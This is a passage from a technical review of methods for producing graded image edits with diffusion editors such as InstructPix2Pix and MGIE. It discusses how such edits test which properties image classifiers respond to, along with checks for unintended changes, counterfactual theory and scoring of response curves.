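$$\begin{aligned}\tilde{\epsilon}(z_t, c_I, c_T) = {} & \epsilon_\theta(z_t, \varnothing, \varnothing) \\ & + s_I\,[\epsilon_\theta(z_t, c_I, \varnothing) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, \varnothing, \varnothing)] \\ & + s_T\,[\epsilon_\theta(z_t, c_I, c_T) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, c_I, \varnothing)].\end{aligned}$$

The image scale $s_I$ multiplies the effect of conditioning on the photograph, and the text scale $s_T$ multiplies the further effect of adding the instruction. Brooks and colleagues found that this order worked better in practice than conditioning on the text first and the image second. To train the model to produce all three estimates, they blanked out only the photograph in 5% of training examples, only the instruction in another 5%, and both in a further 5%.

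Raising the text scale $s_T$ gives a stronger edit, and raising the image scale $s_I$ keeps more of the original's spatial structure. *Focus on Your Instruction* (2023) reports that a higher image scale preserves detail but weakens the instruction's effect, while a higher text scale risks over-editing. *SynCDR* (2024) used InstructPix2Pix to turn photographs of birds into paintings. When the image scale was too low, at 1, the painting occasionally showed a different kind of bird. In a test of a bird classifier, such an edit would change the correct answer along with the property being edited.

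Brooks and colleagues usually got the best results with a text scale between 5 and 10 and an image scale between 1 and 1.5, and they adjusted both for each picture. They also found that changing the random noise produces many different edits from the same photograph and instruction. A graded series therefore has to reuse the same noise at every scale setting, or neighbouring pictures could differ for reasons unrelated to the scale. Repeating the series with different noise would show how much the response curve depends on the noise sample.

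Some of the editor's behavior comes from its training data. After training on 700 human-written examples, the language model GPT-3 generated more than 450,000 editing instructions, each with captions describing the picture before and after the edit. An image generator then turned the captions into pairs of pictures. Each pair shows a complete edit, so InstructPix2Pix had no training examples of partial edits, such as fur that was halfway to black.

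### MGIE

Penzel and Denzler's fur and hair experiments use the editor MGIE, which Fu, Hu and colleagues (2023) based on the design of InstructPix2Pix in *Guiding Instruction-based Image Editing via Multimodal Large Language Models*. MGIE keeps the two-scale formula and adds a language model that takes the photograph as input and is trained to describe briefly what the image would look like after the edit. Another component converts this description into a signal for the diffusion model. The default image scale is 1.5 and the default text scale is 7.5.

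The language model helps when an instruction is vague. For the instruction to make a pizza healthy, MGIE adds vegetable toppings. But the diffusion model then follows an expanded instruction that differs somewhat from what the experimenter wrote. "Change the fur color to black" leaves little to interpret, whereas the result of "make the dog look older" would depend on how the language model interprets ageing, perhaps as a grey muzzle and a thinner coat. An instruction for testing a single property should therefore be as literal as possible, and the expanded version is worth reading.

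In tests without extra training for each dataset, Fu and colleagues found that MGIE did better than InstructPix2Pix on nearly all of their measures. *InstructAny2Pix* (2023), the paper on a competing editor, gives examples in which MGIE described a simple edit correctly but failed to carry it out. Competitors have an interest in finding such cases, but the failure is serious for testing classifiers because if the fur never darkens, the response curve is flat and the network appears to ignore fur colour.

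### The published recipe

Penzel and Denzler made the series for their example photograph of a light-furred dog as follows:

1. They gave MGIE the photograph and the instruction "change the fur color to black".
2. They fixed the image scale at 2.0.
3. They raised the text scale from 1.05 to 14.7 in steps of 0.15, which makes 92 pictures.
4. They ran each of the three cat-and-dog networks on every picture and recorded the outputs.

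Fu and colleagues measured 9.2 seconds for one edit and 36.9 seconds for a batch of eight on an A100 data-centre graphics processor. At those speeds, editing the 92 pictures would take about 14 minutes one at a time, or seven and a half minutes in batches of eight.

The settings differ somewhat between experiments:

| Pictures | Instruction | Image scale | Text scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example dog | "change the fur color to black" | 2.0 | 1.05 to 14.7 |
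| Other light-furred animals | "change the fur color to dark black" | 2.8 | 1.05 to 14.7 |
| Other dark-furred animals | "change the fur color to bright white" | 2.8 | 1.05 to 14.7 |
| Portraits | "change the hair to gray-white color" | 2.5 | 1.05 to 9.75 |

All four image scales are above the range that Brooks and colleagues preferred for InstructPix2Pix. This makes sense because an experimenter cares more about keeping everything else the same than about making a striking edit. The text scales cover far more than the preferred range. Of the 92 pictures of the example dog, 27 have a text scale below 5 and 32 have a text scale above 10.

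The first picture in the series, made at a text scale of 1.05, is already weakly edited, because the instruction has its ordinary weight at 1 and loses its influence only at 0. The classifier's output for the original photograph should therefore be recorded separately. If it differs noticeably from the output for the first picture, even the lowest setting has changed something that affects the classification.

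The recipe has two scales, an image scale and a text scale. To check how much the choice of image scale matters, Penzel and Denzler varied both scales for the fur edit, the image scale between 1.0 and 3.0, and mapped the outputs of all three networks. The image scale mainly moved the point at which predictions flipped, and the order of the networks stayed the same. The unbiased network never flipped, though its output for "cat" rose with the text scale. The network trained on dark dogs changed most abruptly, and the one trained on dark cats changed slightly more gradually. Penzel and Denzler concluded that the text scale controls the actual intervention, and they varied only that scale from then on.

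The result supports comparisons between networks that receive the same pictures. It also shows that the text scale at which a prediction flips has no meaning by itself, because changing the image scale would change it. The result covers only the fur colour edit, and an edit to an object's shape might depend on the image scale differently.

### Edit strength is not fur colour

The horizontal axis of a response curve shows the text scale, which doesn't directly measure how dark the fur is. In Penzel and Denzler's example pictures, two dogs edited with the same instruction and the same settings start to darken at different text scales. This is probably because the formula multiplies the text scale by the difference that the instruction makes to the noise estimate, and this difference depends on the photograph. If the difference is small for one dog, that dog needs a higher scale to reach the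 same shade. The program also applies the formula again at every denoising step, so doubling the scale doesn't necessarily double the change.

Penzel and Denzler describe the relation between scale and picture as non-linear and varying between images. This also affects averages. Suppose one network is tested on pictures of ten dogs, and its output jumps at a different scale for each dog. The average of the ten curves then rises gently even though every curve is steep. Someone who saw only the average would think the network responds gradually to fur colour.

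Even for a single dog, a sudden jump in the curve may mean that the classifier has a sharp threshold, or that the editor darkened the fur abruptly between two settings. Penzel and Denzler's score treats the steps as equally spaced values of the property, but equal steps on the text scale may not change the property by equal amounts. For fur colour, a fairly simple remedy is to measure the average brightness of the fur in each picture and plot the classifier's output against that. Properties such as apparent age are harder to measure.

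The fur darkens gradually in the published series of pictures, but this doesn't follow from how the model was trained. Penzel and Denzler argue that guidance gives smooth transitions because the model learns to interpolate between property states during training. Training covers the cases with and without an instruction, and the guidance formula interpolates between them when the scale is between 0 and 1. Every picture in the series has a scale above 1, where the formula extrapolates.

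Extrapolation also needs a limit. Penzel and Denzler ended their hair-colour series at a text scale of 9.75 because higher scales produced unwanted artefacts, but they continued the fur series to 14.7. No formula gives the right limit, so someone has to choose it by looking at the images, preferably before seeing the classifier's outputs. Otherwise, it would be easy to stop just after the prediction flips.

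### Other ways to grade an edit

Besides the text scale, the amount of added noise can control the strength of an edit. SDEdit, an older editing method, adds noise to the photograph and then removes it with a new caption as the condition. More noise leaves less of the original and allows a bigger change. Brooks and colleagues found that InstructPix2Pix stayed noticeably closer to the input image than SDEdit did at equal edit strength.

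Lu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Granularity Navigation in Image Editing*, examined why more noise causes damage by measuring, at each noise level, what share of the change suggested by the new caption fell outside the intended region. The share was lowest at intermediate levels. With a lot of noise, the picture's layout is not yet fixed, so an instruction to make a round cake square can also alter the background. With little noise, the edit mostly affects texture and can hardly change a shape. If the noise level is used to grade an edit, the stronger versions therefore also tend to have more off-target changes. Lu and colleagues avoid this by keeping the noise within the useful range and controlling the progress of the edit separately.

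#### Directions in a latent space

Before diffusion models, most graded edits came from generative adversarial networks and variational autoencoders. If $w$ is the latent vector of a picture, for some attributes there is a direction $d$ such that the picture generated from $w + \alpha d$ shows more of the attribute as $\alpha$ grows. An experimenter can vary $\alpha$ in equal steps. StylEx similarly uses single style coordinates as the directions.

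The approach requires a latent vector that reproduces the photograph and a generator that can depict its subject. In *Kontinuous Kontext*, Parihar, Patashnik and colleagues (2025) consider its restriction to narrow domains, such as faces, its main limitation. They add that it is hard to apply to diffusion models, which have no similarly compact space to move through. Moving in one direction may also change more than one attribute, as it did in Alipour and colleagues' portraits.

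#### Learned sliders

*Concept Sliders* (2023) moves the direction from the latent vector to the weights of the diffusion model. It trains a low-rank adapter (LoRA), a pair of small matrices $A$ and $B$ whose product is added to an existing weight matrix $W$:

$$W' = W + \alpha B A.$$

The number $\alpha$ is the slider. One way to train the adapter uses pairs of pictures, one before and one after the change. The adapter has to fit the "before" pictures when its sign is negative and the "after" pictures when its sign is positive. *FreeSliders* (2025), which proposes a training-free alternative to Concept Sliders, describes a second setting in that method, the denoising step at which the adapter is first applied. Earlier steps use the original weights, so much of the layout can settle before the slider takes effect.

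Training on pairs is useful when a property is hard to put into words. A dermatologist could define a skin texture by example. But the slider will also learn any other consistent difference within the pairs, such as lighting. Each property also needs its own slider, whereas MGIE needs only a new sentence.

*LoRA Direction Extraction for Controllable Light Toggling in FLUX.1 Kontext* (2026) trains an adapter of this kind only to switch the lights in a scene on or off, depending on the sign of the adapter's weight. The adapter needs very little training data. It also changes lighting, which Penzel and Denzler had trouble doing through text instructions.

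#### Strength controls in newer editors

Parihar and colleagues' model, Kontinuous Kontext, adds a strength setting to the editor Flux Kontext that works for any instruction. The setting ranges from 0 (the unedited photograph) to 1 (the full edit). Training the model requires examples of partial edits, which hardly exist for real photographs, so the researchers made their own. They had Flux Kontext apply a full edit to each of 110,000 pictures, then used an image-morphing model to fill in the steps between the original and the edited version. After they removed sequences with uneven steps or visible faults, 64,000 remained.

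Two early attempts by Parihar and colleagues produced sudden jumps. In one, they supplied the strength as an extra word in the instruction. In the other, a given strength adjusted the model in the same way for every instruction, and some edits, such as changes of material, went too far too quickly. The final version uses both the strength and the instruction to calculate the adjustment. The fur colour onsets present a similar problem, since the same setting takes two dogs to different shades.

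For testing a classifier, a scale with fixed ends has advantages over the text scale because the series can include the unedited photograph and the experimenter doesn't have to guess where to stop. But an edit at strength 0.5 looks about halfway between the two end pictures overall, and its fur colour may not be halfway between theirs.

*SliderEdit* (2025) controls the strength of an edit by training an adapter that suppresses the instruction. With the adapter at full strength, the editor behaves as if the instruction were to keep the image the same. Turning the adapter down brings the edit back. The method works with the editors Flux Kontext and Qwen-Image-Edit.

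Only the two ends of this slider have a training target, so the edit can progress unevenly between them. In a hair-colour example from *SliderEdit++* (Zarei, Nag and colleagues, 2026), SliderEdit and other existing sliders leave the colour almost unchanged over several steps and then switch it abruptly. The adapter's weights grow evenly with the slider, but their effect passes through many layers and comes out uneven. The improved version, SliderEdit++, adds training terms for the settings in between. One requires the prediction at the midpoint of any two slider settings to be close to the average of the predictions at those settings. Another applies the same rule to visual features of the resulting picture, because an even change in the model's internal prediction can still look uneven.

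Zarei and colleagues also introduce a benchmark, SlideBench, with 57 kinds of edits and five examples of each. Its continuity score could be useful for checking any graded series. If $d_1, \dots, d_{T-1}$ are the visual distances between neighbouring pictures in a series of $T$, the score is

$$U = \exp(-\operatorname{std}(d_1, \dots, d_{T-1})),$$

where std is the standard deviation. It equals 1 when all steps are the same size. A slider that does nothing would also score 1, so Zarei and colleagues weight the score by how strongly the last picture shows the intended edit. On their own benchmark, SliderEdit++ had an overall score 18.5% above the best competitor. An independent comparison would be more convincing, but the jumps they document in earlier sliders are a good reason to measure the step sizes before interpreting a response curve.

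#### Guidance in current editors

Zarei and colleagues say that recent editors, including Flux Kontext, Qwen-Image-Edit, FLUX.2, Nano Banana and GPT-Image, produce a fixed edit in one go. Whether an experimenter can still grade the edit by guidance depends mainly on access to the model. Anyone who can run the network can compute its prediction for the instruction and for a neutral request, and blend the two:

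$$\tilde{\epsilon} = (1 - \alpha)\,\epsilon_{\text{edit}} + \alpha\,\epsilon_{\text{neutral}}.$$

This is classifier-free guidance restricted to the range between no edit and the ordinary edit. SliderEdit (Zarei et al.) found that it gives very smooth transitions, as expected from a weighted average. It is therefore a reasonable alternative to the published recipe if the ordinary edit is strong enough.

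Nano Banana and GPT-Image run on their companies' servers, so outside users can't blend the predictions themselves. Unless the provider offers a strength setting, they would have to write phrases like "slightly darker" and "much darker", which may not produce evenly spaced results.

Some properties can be varied without a generative model. In other experiments, Penzel and Denzler blended coloured patches into skin photographs and rotated toy animals on a turntable. The strength of these edits is a known transparency or angle, so the horizontal axis measures the property itself.

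### Editing the picture or the network's activations

All these methods change the picture. One could instead change the classifier's activations, the numbers it computes while processing the picture. If some pattern of activations represents dark fur, strengthening that pattern should have an effect similar to darkening the fur in the picture.

Penzel and Denzler prefer editing the picture to editing the classifier's activations. Editing the picture works for any type of classifier, requires only its outputs, and lets a person see what has changed. In their supplement, they object that a single unit often responds to several unrelated properties, so changing it may change more than the experimenter intends, with no picture in which to see the mistake. They add that sparse autoencoders, which are extra networks that separate activations into more interpretable parts, reduce this problem but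 have to be built for each classifier and may not contain the property in question.

Penzel and Denzler consider one further objection crucial. If a classifier never learned to register fur colour, a light and a dark dog can produce the same activations, so an experimenter who wants to test that property has nothing to edit inside the network.

This last argument is weaker than it looks. If all information passes through a layer and its activations are the same for both dogs, the output must be the same too, so the classifier ignores fur colour. In practice, it is hard to establish that the activations are the same. The obvious way is to run the classifier on a light and a dark version of the same dog, which again requires an edited picture.

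Editing activations is a reasonable option when the classifier's weights are available. It avoids the image editor's artefacts, its varying onsets and whatever it learned from its own training pictures. It can also show where in the network a property has its effect, which an engineer needs to know to remove a bias and can't learn from a response curve. But an edited activation may be a combination of values that no real picture would produce, so the network's response to it may be a poor guide to how it treats photographs.

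An experimenter can also combine the two approaches by running the classifier on the light and dark versions of the dog, copying one layer's activations from the dark run into the light run, and checking whether the prediction moves toward the one for the dark version. The edited picture supplies realistic activations, and the copying shows which layers carry the effect. The copied activations would also reflect any off-target change in the dark picture.

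## Checking that only the intended property changed

A response curve shows that the classifier reacted to the edited pictures, but this is evidence of a reaction to fur colour only if the edit changed little besides the fur. The failed background edits showed that MGIE may alter or replace the animal instead of changing the background. After trying various settings, Penzel and Denzler published two such failures, a cat edited at a text scale of 13.5 and a dog edited at 8.85.

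The response curve alone would not have revealed either problem. If the new animal looked slightly more like a cat, the output for "cat" would have risen, and someone who saw only the curve would have concluded that the network relies on the background.

The edge shading that Penzel and Denzler used instead relies on a Gaussian (a bell-shaped curve) centred on the picture, on the assumption that the animal is in the middle. One way to write such a mask is

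$$I_a(p) = I(p)\,[1 + a\,(1 - G(p))], \qquad G(p) = e^{-\|p - c\|^2 / 2s^2},$$

where $p$ is a pixel's position, $c$ is the centre, $s$ is the width of the bell and $a$ is the strength. A negative $a$ darkens and a positive one brightens. The centre stays as it was, and the far corners get almost the full change.

This edit can't swap the animal for another one, and the experimenter knows exactly what it does to every pixel. But the bell curve doesn't follow the animal's outline. In this formula, a pixel at distance $s$ from the centre gets 39% of the full change, so if a dog fills the frame, the edit darkens its ears and flanks along with the wall behind it. This is a problem because darkening the flanks slightly changes the fur colour, the property that the background was supposed to be compared with.

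A segmentation model, which traces the outline of an object, could be used to confine the change to the background. But this would add a sharp step in brightness around the animal that wasn't in the original picture. Blurring the outline would soften the step, but it would also darken some of the fur again.

### Why a well-trained editor can change the wrong things

Penzel and Denzler suspect that the background failures reflect a theoretical limit. In *Counterfactual Image Editing*, Pan and Bareinboim (2024) describe a picture as generated from nameable features, such as age and hair colour, and many unlabelled ones. Some of the nameable features cause others, and a function then turns all the features into pixels. An edit should show how the same picture would have looked with one feature set differently, which is a question on the counterfactual level of Pearl's hierarchy.

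Their Image Causal Hierarchy Theorem states that labelled pictures almost never determine the answer. Two generators can produce exactly the same distribution of pictures and labels and still edit a given photograph differently.

In their example, 40% of the old people in a collection of portraits have grey hair, compared with 20% of the young. A user asks for an older version of a young man whose hair is not grey. The portraits are fully consistent with two explanations. If age causes greying, his hair might have a 40% chance of turning grey. If a hidden factor is responsible for both age and hair colour, and age itself has no effect on hair, the chance is zero.

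Knowing the causal diagram helps, for instance that age affects hair colour, but Pan and Bareinboim prove that this isn't enough either. One reason is that the picture contains unlabelled features. Suppose half the people smile at any age. The portraits would look the same whether age has no influence on smiling or growing older turns every smile into a straight face and vice versa.

The other reason is that the data determine only proportions. Suppose that 20 of 100 young men have grey hair, and that 40 of the 100 would have it if they were old. If the 20 would still be grey in old age, the other 20 must come from the 80 without grey hair, which is a quarter of them. If none of the 20 would be grey in old age, all 40 must come from the 80, which is half. The probability for the man in the portrait is therefore between 25% and 50%, and collecting more portraits can't narrow that range.

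The theorem probably doesn't explain very well why a dog turns into another animal, because it concerns generators that learn from pictures and labels. InstructPix2Pix and MGIE are trained on synthetic before-and-after pairs, which may contain mistakes but are closer to interventions than a collection of photographs is. Penzel and Denzler also offer a simpler explanation, which is that background edits are rare in that training data. The theorem is more relevant to edits that look natural, such as darker fur that comes with more pointed ears.

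Penzel and Denzler write that they focus on individual inputs to avoid violating the theorem. This doesn't avoid the problem, because Pan and Bareinboim explicitly include edits to a single real photograph. Working with individual pictures does help in practice, because a person can look at each one.

### Restricting the demand to a care set

Pan and Bareinboim respond to their result by weakening the requirement on an edit. The user lists the features that matter, called the care set, and only the probabilities for those features have to fall within the range that the data and the causal diagram allow.

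If the care set contains age and gender, an edit that makes the man older must not change his gender, because the diagram has no arrow from age to gender. His hair and smile may or may not change. If the user adds hair colour to the set, the editor has to turn the hair grey in 25% to 50% of such cases. An editor that keeps everything except age as close as possible to the original would never turn the hair grey, which Pan and Bareinboim count as an error.

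When testing a classifier, an edit to a property need not also change that property's consequences, because the experimenter may want to hold them fixed. This choice doesn't arise when the property doesn't affect the other features.

In one experiment, Pan and Bareinboim made images of coloured handwritten digits, some with a blue bar across the top. The digit and its colour affect whether there is a bar, but the bar affects neither, so removing the bar from a green 1 must leave a green 1. Two of the four generators they compared often changed the digit or its colour as well, because these are correlated with the bar in the training images. The other two, including their own, changed only the bar.

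Their guarantee applies to generators that reproduce the training distribution and have the causal diagram built into their structure. MGIE has no causal diagram built in, so naming a care set doesn't guarantee anything about its edits. The care set still gives the experimenter a checklist, which for the light-furred dog might contain species, ear shape, pose and background brightness.

### Drift along a series of chest X-rays

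*Beyond Target Scores* (Zhou, preprint, July 2026) turns such a checklist into measurements. The images are chest X-rays, and the property is pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs. Patients with effusion often have other findings, such as edema (fluid in the lungs) or a partly collapsed lung, so an editor could raise the effusion score by adding those instead.

Zhou started from 240 real X-rays and had each editor produce series of 20 steps, with five random seeds per X-ray. A fixed classifier then scored every picture for effusion and for 14 other findings, which included an enlarged heart, fractures and medical devices. Three kinds of measurement describe a series:

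- The trend correlation is the rank correlation between the step number and the effusion score. It equals 1 if the score rises at every step.
- The inversion rate is the share of steps at which the effusion score falls.
- The off-target drift of a finding $k$ is the average distance of its score $v_k$ from its value in the original X-ray $x^0$:

$$D_k = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} |v_k(x^t) - v_k(x^0)|.$$

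Zhou reports the median and the 90th percentile of $D_k$ over the 14 findings. The average covers every step, so it also includes a finding that appears halfway through and is gone by the end.

| Editor | Trend correlation | Inversion rate | Median drift | 90th percentile of drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier guidance | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.46 | 0.98 |
| Text prompt | 0.82 | 0.11 | 0.62 | 1.30 |
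| InstructPix2Pix | 0.78 | 0.16 | 0.75 | 1.55 |
| Constrained guidance | 0.88 | 0.06 | 0.20 | 0.33 |

All four editors use the same diffusion model, which had further training on chest X-rays. Classifier guidance follows the gradient of the effusion score $\ell_{\text{eff}}$ and nothing else. The constrained version, Zhou's own, adds a push in the opposite direction for every finding that has moved away from its starting value:

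$$\nabla \ell_{\text{eff}}(x) - \lambda \sum_k w_k\, \text{sgn}\big(v_k(x) - v_k(x^0)\big)\, \nabla \ell_k(x).$$

Here $\ell_k$ is the classifier's raw output for finding $k$, $w_k$ is a weight and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the constraint. Ordinary classifier guidance has the best trend in the table, but its median drift is more than twice that of constrained guidance. InstructPix2Pix did worst on every measure, and some of its pictures had distorted ribs. This is a reason for caution when using MGIE, though dogs and fur colour are much closer than X-rays to the images these models were originally trained on.

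Findings that tend to occur with effusion in the original X-rays drifted most. When Zhou dropped edema from the constraint, the median drift rose by 0.17, while dropping fractures raised it by only 0.01. A care set should therefore start with whatever usually accompanies the property in the data.

The classifier that scores the drift also steers the constrained editor, which gives that editor an advantage. Two drift values in the table also exceed 1, which is impossible under the stated definition because the scores $v_k$ lie between 0 and 1. The ranking of the editors may still hold, but I would not rely on the sizes of the drifts.

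As a check that doesn't depend on the classifier, two radiology trainees sorted 30 series per editor by apparent severity without knowing the intended order. Their rankings correlated with that order at 0.61 for constrained guidance, 0.47 for ordinary guidance and 0.29 for InstructPix2Pix. The confidence intervals for the two guidance methods overlap considerably. A correct order also doesn't prove that the other findings stayed the same.

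Zhou also tested the drift measure by adding an opaque patch to X-rays where effusion fluid would not collect. As the patch grew stronger, the drift rose and the effusion score hardly moved, as they should. However, the measure covers only findings that have a label, so it may miss a distorted rib unless the classifier mistakes the distortion for a fracture.

### Looking at the pictures

The easiest way to check a series of dogs with darkening fur is to look at it. Penzel and Denzler consider human inspection necessary with current editors. For ten animals whose edits they had checked by hand, the fur-colour scores were generally higher than for the average over all pictures, which they take as a sign that checking helps. Averaging many curves that rise at different text scales also lowers the score, which explains part of the gap.

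It helps to display each edited picture next to the original, along with the pixel-by-pixel difference between them. Whoever decides which series to discard should not have seen the classifier's outputs, because they may otherwise be tempted to find fault with the edits that produced unwelcome results.

People overlook faint changes in texture or sharpness that a neural network may respond to. They also tend to look at the fur, because they know it was supposed to change.

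### An edit that should change nothing

Running MGIE with an empty instruction isolates the changes that its compression step makes to every photograph. If the classifier's output for "cat" is 0.05 on the original and 0.12 on the copy that MGIE returns, fur colour did not cause the rise of 0.07.

With a blank instruction, the difference that the text scale multiplies in the guidance formula is zero, so every text scale gives the same picture. A blank instruction therefore shows the traces that all pictures in the series share, but it does not show damage that grows with the text scale, such as the artefacts that made Penzel and Denzler stop their hair-colour series early.

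One can check for that kind of damage by running the full range of text scales with a neutral instruction such as "keep the image the same", or with a request for a change that shouldn't matter. MGIE's language model may expand even a blank instruction into its own description, so the expanded text is worth reading here too. These runs can't reveal a change that only the fur instruction causes, such as more pointed ears.

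### Measuring the property and its companions

Other models can measure what people can judge only roughly by eye. For the dog, one would record the brightness of the fur at each step and use separate models to score species, ear shape and pose. Zhou's measurements then apply directly. The fur should darken steadily with few inversions, and the other scores should stay near their starting values.

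These models need to be independent of the network being tested, and preferably of its training data. A species classifier trained on dark cats and light dogs would label the darkened dog a cat, even if the edit had changed only the fur.

In *Measuring axiomatic soundness of counterfactual image models*, Monteiro, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) show how much a biased measuring model can distort results. They trained one set of measuring models on handwritten digits with random colours, and another on data in which each digit nearly always had its typical hue.

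| Training data of the measuring models | Digits recognised | Average error in hue (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random hues | 99.2% | 1.4 |
| Typical hue for each digit | 90.7% | 6.3 |
| Typical hues, resampled | 96.7% | 4.1 |

For the last row, Monteiro and colleagues resampled the training pictures so that digit and hue became independent. This was possible because 1% of the biased pictures had a random hue. If a collection had no light-furred cats, there would be none to resample. The bias hardly affected how the measuring models ranked different editors, so an imperfect measuring model is safer for choosing between two editors than for confirming that an edit changed only the intended property.

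Confirming that the target property changed doesn't show whether anything else did. Roschewitz, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual contrastive learning*, edited medical images to look as if they came from a different scanner. The results fooled a scanner classifier 95% of the time for chest X-rays and 80% of the time for mammograms, where a single scanner had supplied over 90% of the data. These figures show that the scanner's look changed, but not whether the anatomy stayed the same. Measuring models also miss changes in any feature that nobody thought to measure.

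### Composition, effectiveness and reversibility

Monteiro and colleagues derive three tests from properties that counterfactuals have in every structural causal model. Let $\hat{f}(x, a, b)$ be the picture an editor returns when it changes a property of picture $x$ from $a$ to $b$, and let $d$ be a distance between pictures, such as the average difference per pixel.

- **Composition:** setting a property to the value it already has should change nothing, so $d(x, \hat{f}(x, a, a))$ should be zero. This puts a number on the empty-instruction check.
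- **Effectiveness:** a measuring model applied to $\hat{f}(x, a, b)$ should return $b$.
- **Reversibility:** changing the property and then changing it back should restore the picture, so $d(x, \hat{f}(\hat{f}(x, a, b), b, a))$ should be zero.

The tests were applied to generators that change one digit into another, here with hues independent of the digit. Lower scores are better for composition and reversibility.

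| Editor | Composition | Intended digit recognised | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns the input unchanged | 0.00 | 10.5% | 0.00 |
| VAE that ignores the input picture | 19.04 | 97.1% | 19.04 |
| VAE | 5.98 | 98.7% | 7.67 |
| GAN | 4.92 | 94.3% | 9.22 |

An editor that makes no changes scores perfectly on two of the three tests. *Counterfactual Generative Modeling with Variational Causal Inference* (2024) concludes that the tests can't establish which model is best unless one model wins on all three. Improving one score can also worsen another. When Monteiro and colleagues added or removed smiles in portraits, a model that kept all 42 of its latent variables from the original scored 3.7 on composition, where lower is better, and 0.85 out of 1 on accuracy, which a measuring model assessed by checking for the new expression. Keeping only 8 variables raised accuracy to 0.93 but worsened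 composition to 20.9.

Repeating an edit that should change nothing reveals damage that builds up gradually. Over ten rounds, the distance between the VAE's output and the original grew from 5.98 to 17.36, close to the distance for the version that doesn't use the input. The picture still showed the right digit in the right colour but kept almost nothing else of the original.

The tests are still used for newer generators. *Diffusion Counterfactual Generation with Semantic Abduction* (2025) applies them to diffusion models. *Counterfactual Identifiability via Dynamic Optimal Transport* (2025) suggests a stricter form of composition, which compares edits made one after another with the same edits made at once. For the dog, this would mean darkening the fur and then the background, and comparing the result with a single edit that darkens both.

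Reversibility is harder to interpret for fur colour. A black coat could have been cream or golden before the edit, so even a perfect editor might not restore the original colour. More seriously, if darkening the fur makes the ears more pointed and lightening it makes them rounder again, the picture returns to where it started and the test doesn't detect the change in the ears. Composition doesn't detect it either, because it never changes the fur colour.

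Only the effectiveness test can detect unintended changes, and only if somebody measures ear shape as well as fur colour. In the digit experiments, a VAE that changed the digit got the hue wrong by 1.3 percentage points on average when digit and hue were independent in its training data. The error was 10.7 points when each digit had a typical hue and the training data contained no exceptions.

### Editing twice

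Research on text shows how to correct for an editor's unintended changes as well as detect them. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) study reward models, which score language models' answers and are used to train them. To test whether a positive tone raises the score, they have a language model rewrite answers in the opposite tone and compare the scores. But the rewriter also corrects typos, so simply comparing the original with the rewrite mixes the effect of tone with the effect of better spelling.

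Their solution is to rewrite the rewrite back to the original tone, and to compare the two rewritten versions with each other. Both now have correct spelling, and only the tone differs. For a light-furred dog $x$ and a classifier output $C$, the same idea would replace

$$C(\text{dark}(x)) - C(x) \quad \text{with} \quad C(\text{dark}(x)) - C(\text{light}(\text{dark}(x))).$$

Reber and colleagues prove that the average of such differences is an unbiased estimate of the causal effect under two assumptions. The unintended changes must follow the same distribution in both directions, and their effect on the score must simply add to the effect of the property. The unintended changes then contribute equally to both terms on average, so their contributions cancel.

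With pictures, this should work for traces that MGIE leaves regardless of the instruction, such as slight blurring or a shift in contrast. It does not work for the ears, which become pointed when the edit goes in one direction and round when it goes in the other. This violates the first assumption, so their whole effect stays in the difference. The second assumption is doubtful for an output between 0 and 1, because the same blur can change the output a lot near the decision threshold and hardly at all near 0 or 1. The network's raw outputs, before they are converted into shares, may be a better choice.

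A typo needs correcting only once, but the VAE's pictures got worse with every round of editing. The re-lightened dog has been through the editor twice and the dark one only once, so the two pictures may differ in quality as well as color. Sending the dark picture through a second time with a neutral instruction would make the comparison fairer.

The proof also concerns averages over many texts and a property with two values. For one photograph, an experimenter can average over different noise samples, which removes random errors but leaves any mistake the editor makes every time it edits this dog. A graded series would need a return edit for each step, and the re-lightened coats would have to match in shade.

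Even without the correction, running the classifier on the re-lightened dog is informative. Reber and colleagues found that answers rewritten twice got noticeably different rewards from the originals, even though their tone had returned to what it was. Similarly, the classifier's output for "cat" might stay high after the dog's fur is light again. This would show either that the editor had left behind another change that the classifier responds to, or that the fur had not fully returned to its original shade. Measuring the fur would help to tell which.

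## Scoring the response and testing it against chance

A classifier gives one output for each picture in a graded edit series, and plotting these outputs against edit strength gives the response curve. A person can study one curve by eye, but comparing three networks on hundreds of photographs requires a numerical score. Penzel and Denzler summarise each curve by how much the output changes per step. They then use a permutation test to judge whether the outputs follow a pattern or could be in random order.

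### An average change per step

Let $F_\theta(I_x)$ be the network's output for the version of a picture in which the property has the value $x$. The gradient $\nabla_x F_\theta(I_x)$ is the rate at which this output changes as $x$ grows. The expected property gradient magnitude is the average size of that rate:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[|\nabla_X F_\theta(I_X)|\big] = \int |\nabla_x F_\theta(I_x)|\; p(x)\, dx \approx \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} |\nabla_x F_\theta(I_{x_i})|.$$

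The density $p(x)$ weights each value of the property. The absolute value makes a fall in the output count as much as a rise. The approximation on the right replaces the integral with an average over the $N$ pictures in the series and assumes that their property values are equally spaced and equally important.

Penzel and Denzler estimate the gradient at each picture from the outputs around it, using Fornberg's finite differences as implemented in NumPy, a Python library for numerical work. If the outputs are $f_1, \dots, f_N$, one step apart, the estimate at picture $i$ is the central difference $(f_{i+1} - f_{i-1})/2$, half the difference between its neighbours' outputs. The first and last pictures have only one neighbour each, so NumPy by default uses $f_2 - f_1$ and $f_N - f_{N-1}$ there.

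Here is an example with invented numbers. A series of six pictures shows a light-furred dog getting darker, and a network gives these outputs for "cat":

| Picture | Output | Calculation | Size of the gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.20 − 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.20 | (0.40 − 0.10) / 2 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 0.40 | (0.70 − 0.20) / 2 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.70 | (0.90 − 0.40) / 2 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.90 | (0.95 − 0.70) / 2 | 0.125 |
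| 6 | 0.95 | 0.95 − 0.90 | 0.05 |

The six sizes add up to 0.925, and dividing by six gives a score of 0.154, which means the output changes by about 15 percentage points per step on average. Penzel and Denzler likewise read a score of 0.01 as an average change of one percent per step.

A simpler estimate uses forward differences, which are the changes from each picture to the next. In the example they are 0.10, 0.20, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.05, and their average is 0.17. This average is easy to interpret because it is the total distance the output moves, up and down, divided by the number of steps. The two estimates are usually close in a long series, unless the output jumps back and forth from one picture to the next.

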